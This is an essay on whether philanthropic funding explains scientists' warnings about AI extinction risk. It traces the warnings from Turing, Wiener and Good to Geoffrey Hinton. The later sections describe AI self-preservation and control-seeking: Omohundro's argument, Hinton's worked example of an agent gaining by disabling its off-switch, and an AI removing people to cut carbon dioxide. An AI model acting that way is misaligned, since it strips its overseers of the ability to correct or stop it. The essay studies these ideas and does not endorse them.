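# Senior AI Researchers Who Warned of Extinction Risk Without Safety-Philanthropy Funding

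## The dispute over money and the test it suggests

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans. People who take it seriously mostly worry about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend and can no longer correct. For about a decade, a few wealthy donors have funded a large share of the research and advocacy on the subject, and critics say this money is the source of the fear.

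Critics who say donors produced the fear of AI need to explain why senior scientists without their money came to share it. Several have said publicly that AI could end humanity, or push it aside, at a time when no such donor is known to have paid them. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had no known funding of this kind when he gave his warning in 2023, though a charitable gift has since supported his advocacy. These scientists may have reached their view independently, or they may have picked it up from colleagues who did have the money. In the second case, their warnings would weaken the critics' argument less than they first appear to.

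### Who pays

Safety philanthropy is charitable money given mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Much of it comes from donors in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. The movement's early causes included malaria and farm animals. It took up AI largely because of longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Longtermists reason that extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, so even a small chance of it justifies spending a lot to reduce the risk.

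The largest grantmaker by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the grants it recommends are paid for by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, but that includes global health and animal welfare as well as AI. Its AI safety funding is smaller and mostly recent. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that programme puts funding for technical AI safety, security and the training of new people at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. The total for August 2026 alone was $352 million, about as much as for all of 2025.

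The most convenient source on the other funders is the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum for people seeking or giving grants. Its compiler gives the following estimates for the larger funders.

| Funder | What it is | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60m | $350m |
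| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund of Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250m |

These figures are often best guesses from public information, and some dollars appear in more than one row. The compiler's $400 million for Coefficient Giving differs from the organisation's own $351 million, probably because the two counts define "safety" differently. Even so, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the 2025 total. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its staff call themselves and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and ask other donors to join them and correct their blind spots.

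Much of the new money arriving depends on the value of AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on AI in general. So the people who pay for warnings about the industry also stand to gain from it, and critics and defenders interpret this in opposite ways.

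### The accusation

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's "AI czar", wrote on X that public distrust of AI was the product of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that his evidence included polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. Sacks attributed the difference to "propaganda money". The comparison is weak evidence for that, because the two countries differ in many ways besides grants from donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, and a respondent who worries about "harms" may be thinking of losing a job rather than extinction.

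Sacks drew on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of tech culture who has spent years mapping the organisations that work on extinction risk. She found hundreds of them and traced much of their money to a small group of donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who gave heavily until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. She put their combined giving at more than $1 billion and concluded that the movement was "a top down one" with no grassroots. That total is a fair measure of the donors' reach, but a poorer guide to why anyone was afraid in 2023, because it may include money given after people had already formed their views.

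In September 2026 the argument spread from a podcaster's feed to Congress. On 7 September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". The post spread very fast, and dozens of members of Congress called for action. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the suspicion that followed. Parker Thayer, a researcher, looked at which accounts had amplified Coxon in the first minutes and saw the start of a "well-funded PR operation" for regulation. He placed the amplifiers in the same overlapping funding networks as the AI firms, naming Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's fund. Elon Musk agreed that someone had long been preparing the ground for a "psy op". By Thayer's logic, Musk's ownership of a rival AI company should count against his testimony too.

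Trump joined in a week later, declaring "I am the Hoax Buster" in a post on 14 September that likened fear of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He also called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and accused Democrats of stoking them (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). The Defense Department, meanwhile, posted the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an administration casting effective altruists as the enemy.

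Conservative reporters targeted the donors. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, relayed the charge that Moskovitz's network was fuelling a coordinated campaign to shape policy, and Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar case about Anthropic's allies. A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, among the builders. Both have said they are not effective altruists.

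The left has its own version of this criticism. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. That argument is about the motives of the rich and hardly addresses whether anyone else's fear is sincere.

Most of these charges concern the public and Congress. Sacks was explaining a poll, and Thayer was explaining a viral thread. Only the adviser's "pipeline" charge concerns where the belief came from, and that charge is harder to defend when a scientist holds the same belief without safety-philanthropy funding.

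### The reply

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that agreement from some wealthy people "isn't an argument against" a risk. He is right, but Sacks was making a claim about why people are afraid, and a fear that donors fund can still be justified. Adelstein's other point is a stronger objection to Sacks. He said most people worry about AI because of cheating, bias and jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If donors were driving public opinion, one would expect it to follow their priorities more closely. But that was in 2025, and by September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, according to a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites.

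A different reply turns the causation round. Donors may look for people who are already worried and then pay them, in which case a list of worried grantees tells us about the donors' taste and nothing about what the grants did. Coefficient Giving supplies a possible example. It recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and it did so 12 days after its first conversation with him. Twelve days is not long in which to manufacture a conviction. (Coefficient Giving doesn't say what Tsimerman thought before that conversation, so this is a likely case of money following concern and no more than that.)

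The donors must have got the idea from somewhere too. Staff at Coefficient Giving write that "the theoretical argument" convinced them long before there was much evidence from real systems. Their chief executive, Alexander Berger, joined more than a decade ago to work on global health and was a bit sceptical of the AI work. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that outsiders found the interest "really weird" at the time. This account flatters the funder, but nobody paid the first donor to believe in the risk, so at least that donor's belief needs another explanation.

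Funding still has some influence. Grants let people who are worried about AI work on the problem full time and train others. MATS, a research training programme that Coefficient Giving supports, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Someone whose career depends on a danger has a reason to keep believing in it. A donor can choose a person for their views, and the salary can then make those views harder to give up.

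Opponents of AI regulation also have wealthy backers. The super PAC Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes its purpose as discouraging AI regulation. The PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while political committees on the safety side had become a major source of funds. Anyone who discounts a view because somebody rich pays to promote it would have to discount both views, and would then have to look at people whom neither side paid.

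### Three claims in one accusation

"The donors bought the fear" can mean that money created the belief, spread it, or shaped its content. People switch between these meanings, and the unfunded scientists are much more relevant to some of them than to others.

The claim worth testing is that without the donors, far fewer serious researchers would believe AI could cause extinction. A handful of cases can only make this claim more or less likely, whereas a single clear counterexample would refute the absolute claim that nobody would fear extinction from AI without being paid to. Hardly anyone would defend the absolute claim if pressed. How much a case changes the odds depends on how surprising it would be if the critics were right. A scientist who came to the worry through his own work, and can say when and how, would be quite surprising. One who changed his mind after reading a grantee's book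 would not be surprising at all, since successful funding would produce such cases. The dates of warnings also matter, because a warning made before the donors arrived cannot be a result of their funding.

The comparison can show very little about whether money spread the belief. Even if every senior scientist who warned of extinction had done so without funding from anyone, donors could still have paid for the conferences, courses and press work that carried those warnings to the public. An eminent person with no financial stake would also be the best spokesman for a paid campaign. Testing the claim would require studying what people heard, from whom, and whether their views changed afterwards. Unfunded scientists would be relevant only as one small audience, in that one could ask how the idea reached them.

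Whether money shaped the content is a question about framing, meaning what researchers say the danger is, how it would come about and what should be done. Donors have preferences about this. The compiler of the *ai safety funder bulletin* lists certificates for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities. If funded researchers ask for such measures while unfunded ones describe a different danger and want different remedies, that would be consistent with money having shaped the content. But it would be equally consistent with donors choosing grantees who already said these things. If the two groups sound alike, either the money made no difference or both groups drew on the same sources. Comparing one person's statements before and after a grant removes differences between people, but changes in the world and the technology could still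 explain a shift.

### Who counts as unfunded

Researchers can be connected to donors in three ways, and treating them as the same would decide the question in advance. Direct funding is safety-philanthropy money for a researcher's own work, laboratory or advocacy. Institutional funding is money that goes to a researcher's university or colleagues but not to the researcher's own work. For example, Coefficient Giving supported Percy Liang at Stanford University to create Cybench, a set of tests for the hacking skills of AI models. That support is direct funding for Liang and institutional funding for a Stanford colleague with no part in the project. Contact without payment means signing a letter, attending a meeting or joining an organisation that such donors support, without taking money for it.

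Some cases are hard to classify. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. A scientist who worked there the following year counts as institutionally funded, or as directly funded if the money paid for that scientist's own team, which an outsider would struggle to establish. Salaries and shares from AI companies are not safety philanthropy, so they don't count as direct funding here, but they are a financial interest. The critics whom Ough describes think that AI companies profit from alarm because regulation would shut out smaller competitors. A researcher described here as "unfunded" therefore had no safety-philanthropy money but may still have had a financial interest.

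The comparison group consists of senior researchers, with a reputation in AI or a neighbouring science, who have stated publicly that AI could end or displace humanity and who had no known direct funding at the time of the statement. "Displace" covers scientists who speak of machines eclipsing or replacing people without saying that everyone dies. This is a looser idea than extinction risk, so including it adds a few cases but makes the group less precise. Because funding is judged at the time of each statement, the same person can count as unfunded for an early statement and funded for a later one. Institutional funding and contact without payment do not disqualify anyone, because excluding people on those grounds would leave few living researchers at any large university. They do weaken a case, however, and need to be reported wherever they occur.

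Checking the last condition means looking in three places. Several funders publish their grants. The *ai safety funder bulletin* found 226 from Coefficient Giving for 2025, and Manifund, a smaller platform, makes everything public. Universities often announce large gifts. Researchers declare support in paper acknowledgements, conflict-of-interest statements and sometimes interviews.

A search like this may miss a payment, so finding none doesn't prove that there was none. The bulletin's compiler went through Coefficient Giving's public list but does not know how much the organization gave to AI safety in unpublished grants. Coefficient Giving's staff also advise more than 20 individual donors, whose gifts may not appear in its records. Some funders give through intermediaries, so the original donor's name may be missing from the final grant. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants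 to individuals, has not posted a payout report in a long time.

Even a complete public record may not name the researcher. A typical entry, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Risk Management Frameworks (2024)*, records a $713,000 grant to the Initiative for work on risk management and AI standards. It mentions a related grant to a research centre but does not name any scientist who would do the work. Speaking fees and travel rarely appear in any record.

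Disclosure is also mostly voluntary. No regulator requires people in AI safety to declare such conflicts, as *Who Funds the Watchdogs* complains. That newsletter article is about SaferAI, which rates AI companies. SaferAI's main funder, Tallinn, also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Many journals require authors to list their funding, but scientists who discuss extinction risk in newspaper interviews face no such requirement.

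Because funding records are incomplete, we can usually say only that a living researcher had no known grant. The gaps matter less for earlier cases, because scientists were warning about intelligent machines long before Coefficient Giving's grants began in 2014 and Tallinn's fund started in 2019.

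## Warnings by Turing, Wiener and Good, before safety philanthropy existed

Three well-known mathematicians described machines escaping human control decades before the first AI safety organisation was founded: Alan Turing in 1951, Norbert Wiener in 1960 and I. J. Good in 1965. The oldest such organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. There were no safety donors when the three men gave their warnings, so none can have paid for them. It is less clear that they had the same danger in mind as today's researchers, or that they were predicting extinction.

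### Turing: machines that learn

Turing laid the mathematical foundations of the general-purpose computer in 1936. According to Copeland's introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing gave it as a talk around 1951 on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme that followed each talk with a panel discussion. Turing disputed the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. He proposed a fairly simple machine that would learn from experience, with a teacher who had one key for pleasure and another for pain.

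Turing expected that, if such machines were possible, they would before long outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore thought we should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way mentioned in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

In this passage, Turing explains why machines might become cleverer than people, but not why cleverer machines would take control or what they would do with it. He also doesn't describe anyone dying.

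Turing came a little closer to warning of extinction in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said a thinking machine might be cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could control such machines by cutting the power when it mattered, he said, they would still feel humbled as a species. He compared this to being superseded by pigs or rats, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. The danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote". A superseded species might die out, but Turing talked mainly about the humiliation of being superseded.

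In both talks, Turing was trying to win an argument about whether machines could think, not to raise an alarm. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, traces that argument to 1949, when Turing met his strongest opposition and took part in seminars on "Mind and Machine" at Manchester University. He also stresses Turing's irony and willingness to write propaganda for machine intelligence. *Erewhon* is a satire, so Turing's line about machines taking control may be partly a tease. The BBC talk is harder to read that way, because Turing said the danger could certainly "give us anxiety" and refused to offer the usual comfort that some human trait would always be beyond a machine.

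### Wiener: machines too fast to correct

Norbert Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine could be dangerous without being cleverer than people if it was fast and hard to follow.

Wiener's main example was a program that plays checkers. The simplest kind gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to favour the factors associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that their makers had already lost fully effective control of them.

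The difference in speed between people and machines does no harm in checkers, but it causes trouble in other settings, because people may work out what a machine is doing only long after it has finished. An off switch doesn't solve this, since someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he gets no information about where his limbs are. If people cannot step in once a machine has started, he argued, they need to have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

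Wiener gave several examples of machines and wishes with bad purposes. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener also thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the button in a nuclear war. They would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring in those games did not match what the country wanted, a machine might win on points in a war that the country did not survive.

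The article therefore mentions human extinction, but only extinction by nuclear weapons, and only as a reason why training data would be scarce. The passage on loss of control is more general. Wiener thought that neither a machine nor a slave could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. As machines improved, he thought, the machine dominance Butler had foreseen came "nearer and nearer". He supported this with the example of a clever Greek slave who manages his duller Roman master. The comparison is doubtful, because a slave has wishes of his own before anyone enslaves him, while a machine gets its goals from its makers, at least at first.

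Wiener's immediate reason for writing was to take stock some 13 years after his book *Cybernetics*, and to correct the public belief that a machine could produce only what people had put into it. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, traces his concern back to his wartime work on anti-aircraft guns, which led him to study feedback and then its social consequences. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), Wiener describes deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of his field.

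### Good: the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team. Later writers quote his argument more than any other from this period. As Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, presents it, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
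2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

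The first three steps are close to true by definition. The fourth is not, and Good says only that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. It would not happen if each improvement made the next much harder to find. If one redesign made the machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, the improvements would never stop, but the total gain would stay below 22%. An explosion requires the gains to stay large enough from one generation to the next, and Good did not examine whether they would.

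Good did answer two weaker objections. B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that for about double the cost of such a machine, one could probably build an ultraintelligent one. A science fiction story had imagined a machine refusing to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good pointed out that the machine could gradually improve itself instead.

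The condition in Good's fifth step is that the machine explains how to control it. This helps only if the machine is already docile enough to give honest advice, and Good did not say how to make it docile.

Good had been blunter a few years earlier in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined a machine costing perhaps $100 million that could design a better one, after which people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He wrote that the result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. This is the only one of these texts in which extinction could result from what superior machines choose to do, though Good gave no probability for it.

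The 1959 paper also contains an early argument for a gradual transition. Good thought no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was near a critical size, so the world might go very quickly from having no useful machine to having a great many. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

By 1965 the emphasis had changed. Good's paper of that year, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", is on balance a plea to build such a machine quickly, and it opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on doing so. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at a minimum of £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the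 machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make it redundant.

Good had backers with an interest in computers. He was working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service when he gave the lecture that became the 1959 paper, and IBM sponsored the lecture. In 1965 he looked forward to "large grants" for further development. If money affected his views, it more likely made him keen to build the machine than afraid of it, and the opening of the 1965 paper fits that influence better than the ending of the 1959 paper does.

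Good later changed his mind about the opening. In a 1998 biographical note, which James Barrat quotes in his book *Our Final Invention*, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The note, written two years before MIRI was founded, is the closest any of the three came to predicting extinction.

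### What they had and what they lacked

| Theme of later warnings | Turing | Wiener | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass human intelligence | Yes, soon after they start to think | Unnecessary for the danger | Yes, probably before 2000 |
| Machines improve themselves | Through learning and conversation | Through learning | Yes, by redesign |
| A badly chosen goal causes disaster | No | Yes, the central point | Touched on in 1959 |
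| Events move too fast for people | Machines soon outstrip us | Yes, the central point | Yes, a very short transition |
| Everyone dies | No | Only through nuclear war | Possible in 1959, expected by 1998 |
| Remedy | None | Get the purpose right before starting | Build early, with a docile machine |

Turing, Wiener and Good did not explain why a machine would resist being switched off. In a 2008 paper summarised by Timelines Wiki, Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI will tend to preserve itself and acquire resources. This helps fill the gap in Turing's argument, since a machine with almost any goal would then have some use for control. None of the three earlier writers discussed a machine that behaves well under testing in order to misbehave later.

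Policy is also missing. In these texts nobody asks for a pause, a licence, a liability law or a treaty. The closest thing is Wiener's remark that we cannot always assume that the faster we "rush ahead" with new powers, the better. By contrast, off-switches, speed limits and liability laws are among Jaan Tallinn's funding priorities today. So if donors have shaped the content of the warnings, their influence is more likely to show in the remedies than in the basic danger, which was in print before any of them gave money. (There is an innocent explanation too. In 1960 the machines to regulate were playing checkers.)

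### A shared ancestry

The warnings of Turing, Wiener and Good are better evidence of an idea circulating among mathematicians than of three independent discoveries. Turing and Wiener both cite Butler, whose letter "Darwin Among the Machines" appeared in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the letter's idea into *Erewhon* (1872), where people and machines evolve together because the market rewards people for making better machines. Good knew Turing from the war, and in his 1959 paper he repeated something Wiener had told him.

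Later writers, including those with safety-philanthropy money, drew on these warnings. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a MIRI paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's argument. So does *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, an introduction to the work of CSER, a Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggests that Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of the argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell credits Wiener with stating the problem of giving machines the right purpose. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline hosted on Open Philanthropy's website, traces the idea of machine takeover to Turing in 1951 and the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good in 1959.

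Some later warnings may be rediscoveries. Sinick (2013), in a LessWrong post titled *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, was struck by how much Wiener's article overlapped with the forum's discussions of AI. But Good's passage was famous, and a researcher could have learned the argument from it, or from a colleague who had read it, without a donor being involved. When a funded and an unfunded scientist describe the same danger today, they may both be drawing on these earlier writings, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between people who had worked it out separately.

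### Why it took so long to spread

The idea arose without safety philanthropy, but for 35 years after Good's paper it had only scattered advocates and no organisation behind it. Timelines Wiki lists the computer scientist Edward Fredkin in 1979, Vernor Vinge's essay on the "technological singularity" in 1993 and Bill Joy's article in *Wired* in 2000. Peter Thiel and Tallinn then became the main funders of a small field with close ties to transhumanism, a movement for enhancing humans through technology. The idea began to receive wide attention in 2014, with Bostrom's book and public statements by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus in 2016 and greatly increased its giving from about then.

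A critic can accept all of this and still say that money turned an old speculation into a movement. The dates are consistent with that view, since Thiel and Tallinn were donating before 2014. They are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that people took the argument more seriously as the machines improved, especially after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. We can't tell which explanation is right from texts written in the 1950s and 1960s. Better evidence would be the testimony of a scientist who knew the argument for years without acting on it and can say what changed his mind.

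## Geoffrey Hinton before and after a safety grant

By 2015 at the latest, Geoffrey Hinton knew the argument that clever machines might escape control, but for years he did not treat it as urgent. He raised the alarm in May 2023, aged 75, with no known grant from safety philanthropy. In January 2026 his university announced that Good Ventures was giving US$700,000 to support his advocacy. Unlike the texts of the 1950s and 1960s, his case therefore includes one person's statements from before and after the funding.

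### Hopeless, but in no hurry

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He worked on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, through decades when most of the field had given up on them. By 2015 he was also working for Google. Raffi Khatchadourian saw him talking to Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society conference while reporting *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom for The New Yorker. Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was in the hopeless camp, because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

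Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. He compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

So Hinton held one of the main premises of his later warning eight years before he gave it, while an AI company was paying him. But he was also standing next to Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before and whose institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Hinton had therefore met the people who were spreading the argument, though they weren't paying him. We can't tell from this where he got the premise, and the remark about babies sounds like his own.

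In 2015, Hinton was 67 and thought the danger was at least 55 years away, so he had no reason to hurry and could reasonably leave it to somebody else.

### The change of early 2023

The *New York Times* reported on 1 May 2023 that Hinton was leaving Google. In an interview that day for *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), Hinton said he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" but now saw a significant chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He had been unable to sleep for months.

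Hinton said the trigger was PaLM, a Google language model that shocked him because it could explain why a joke was funny. For 49 of the 50 years he had worked on neural networks, he had assumed that brains were better and that the programs were feeble imitations. He now thought that digital intelligence might be the better kind, and that it might overtake people in 20 years or even five.

Hinton's account would be surprising if donors had produced his fear. The evidence that persuaded him came from his employer's laboratory and concerned how artificial networks compare with brains, a subject few people know better. A program that explains jokes is weak evidence that machines will surpass us, but the question here is why he changed his mind, and he can say what persuaded him and roughly when.

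One reason to discount his account a little is that he remembers it as tidier than it was. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that he said at a public lecture in November 2026 that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. That fits poorly with what he told Bostrom in 2015.

Hinton also had colleagues who were worried about the risks. He called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks" in *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview for The New Yorker's politics podcast. He told Lazarus that he regularly talked to Ilya Sutskever, his former student and then the chief scientist of OpenAI, who was "quite concerned". Open Philanthropy had reportedly funded OpenAI. It would be a stretch to say that this money influenced Hinton's opinions through Sutskever, though some of Sutskever's arguments may have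 influenced them.

Hinton gave several reasons for leaving Google. He was finding it harder to remember the fine details that technical work requires. He wanted to praise Google's conduct, and thought people would be more likely to believe him if he had left. He also wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google's business. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* quotes him as saying, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." Google had not told him what to say, but he thought that anyone who works for an organisation self-censors.

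This supports the critics' general premise, since Hinton says a salary affected what he said in public. But the salary came from the industry, and it kept him quiet. If other employees of AI companies feel the same pressure, public warnings understate how worried they are. The same reasoning would apply to charitable money, which Hinton's work later received.

### Copies that pool what they learn

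Hinton's argument has three parts, and the part about learning is the most technical and the most his own. A neural network stores what it knows in its weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. Two copies with the same weights behave identically, even on different computers. The copies can therefore divide up the work of learning:

1. Give each copy different material to read.
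2. Each copy works out how every one of its weights should change to reduce its errors on that material.
3. Average the proposed changes across all the copies.
4. Apply the average to every copy, so that they are identical again and each has learnt from everything that any of them read.

If there are *n* copies and copy *i* calculates a change Δᵢ to a weight *w*, then each copy moves from *w* to *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/*n*. This is an ordinary way to train large models.

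People can't copy connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains are wired the same way. We have to turn what we know into sentences, and the listener has to work out what to change in his own head. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports Hinton's example of quantum mechanics, which takes a long and painful time to teach to somebody else.

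In the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), Hinton claims that future AI systems will be "billions of times better" than people at sharing information. This is about right as arithmetic. Written English carries about one bit of information per letter once you allow for how predictable it is, so a sentence of 100 letters carries about 100 bits. In a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, the weights total 16 trillion bits, or 160 billion times as much. A person who speaks one such sentence every five seconds transmits 20 bits a second. A data-centre link that carries 400 billion bits a second is 20 billion times as fast and could send all the weights in 40 seconds.

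It is less clearly right as a comparison of understanding. Most of those 16 trillion bits repeat what the other copies already have. The sentence "the bridge is out" contains very few bits but can completely change what a driver does, because the driver already knows about bridges. But this part of the argument holds even if only one bit in a million of the machine's traffic is useful, because the machine would still be sharing information 20,000 times as fast as the person.

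Two further limits matter more in practice. First, a model learns less from averaging the lessons of 1,000 copies than from 1,000 lessons in a row, because the copies all start from the same place and partly learn the same things. Second, copies pool what they learn mainly during training. The copies of a chatbot that answer the public usually run with fixed weights, so the others don't learn what one copy picks up in a conversation. When Hinton told Lazarus that all the copies know a thing "instantly", he was describing what digital hardware allows more than what companies normally do with it.

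Hinton also asked Lazarus to imagine a doctor who has seen 100 million patients. A human doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years sees 200,000, so an AI with 100 million patients would have the experience of 500 careers. If a disease affects one person in two million, the human doctor has about a 10% chance of ever seeing a case, while the AI would have seen about 50. Hinton offered this as a benefit of AI, and better learning alone does not threaten anyone.

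He adds that digital intelligence does not die with its hardware, since someone can store the weights and run them on another machine. Turing had made nearly the same two points on the radio in 1951, though his machines learnt from each other by talking, which Hinton's do not need to do.

### Why a machine would want control

Hinton thinks a capable machine could become dangerous because having more control makes it easier to achieve other goals. In 2023 he illustrated this with a baby in a highchair who drops a spoon, waits for his mother to pick it up, and drops it again. Hinton said the baby is trying to get control of his mother. He argues that people will let AI systems set their own subgoals because that makes the systems efficient, and that one of those subgoals will be to get more control.

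The reasoning is the same whether an agent's main goal is curing a disease or selling shoes. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running, and a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is then 72%. Disabling the switch raises that to 90%, so the agent has a reason to do it unless it also cares about leaving the switch alone.

Hinton has since refined this. In September 2026, he gave the example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A moderately intelligent AI would see that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton therefore thinks a superintelligent machine could be dangerous even if it understood us perfectly well. It might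 still not care, because at present the "main concern" of these systems is to achieve whatever goal they have.

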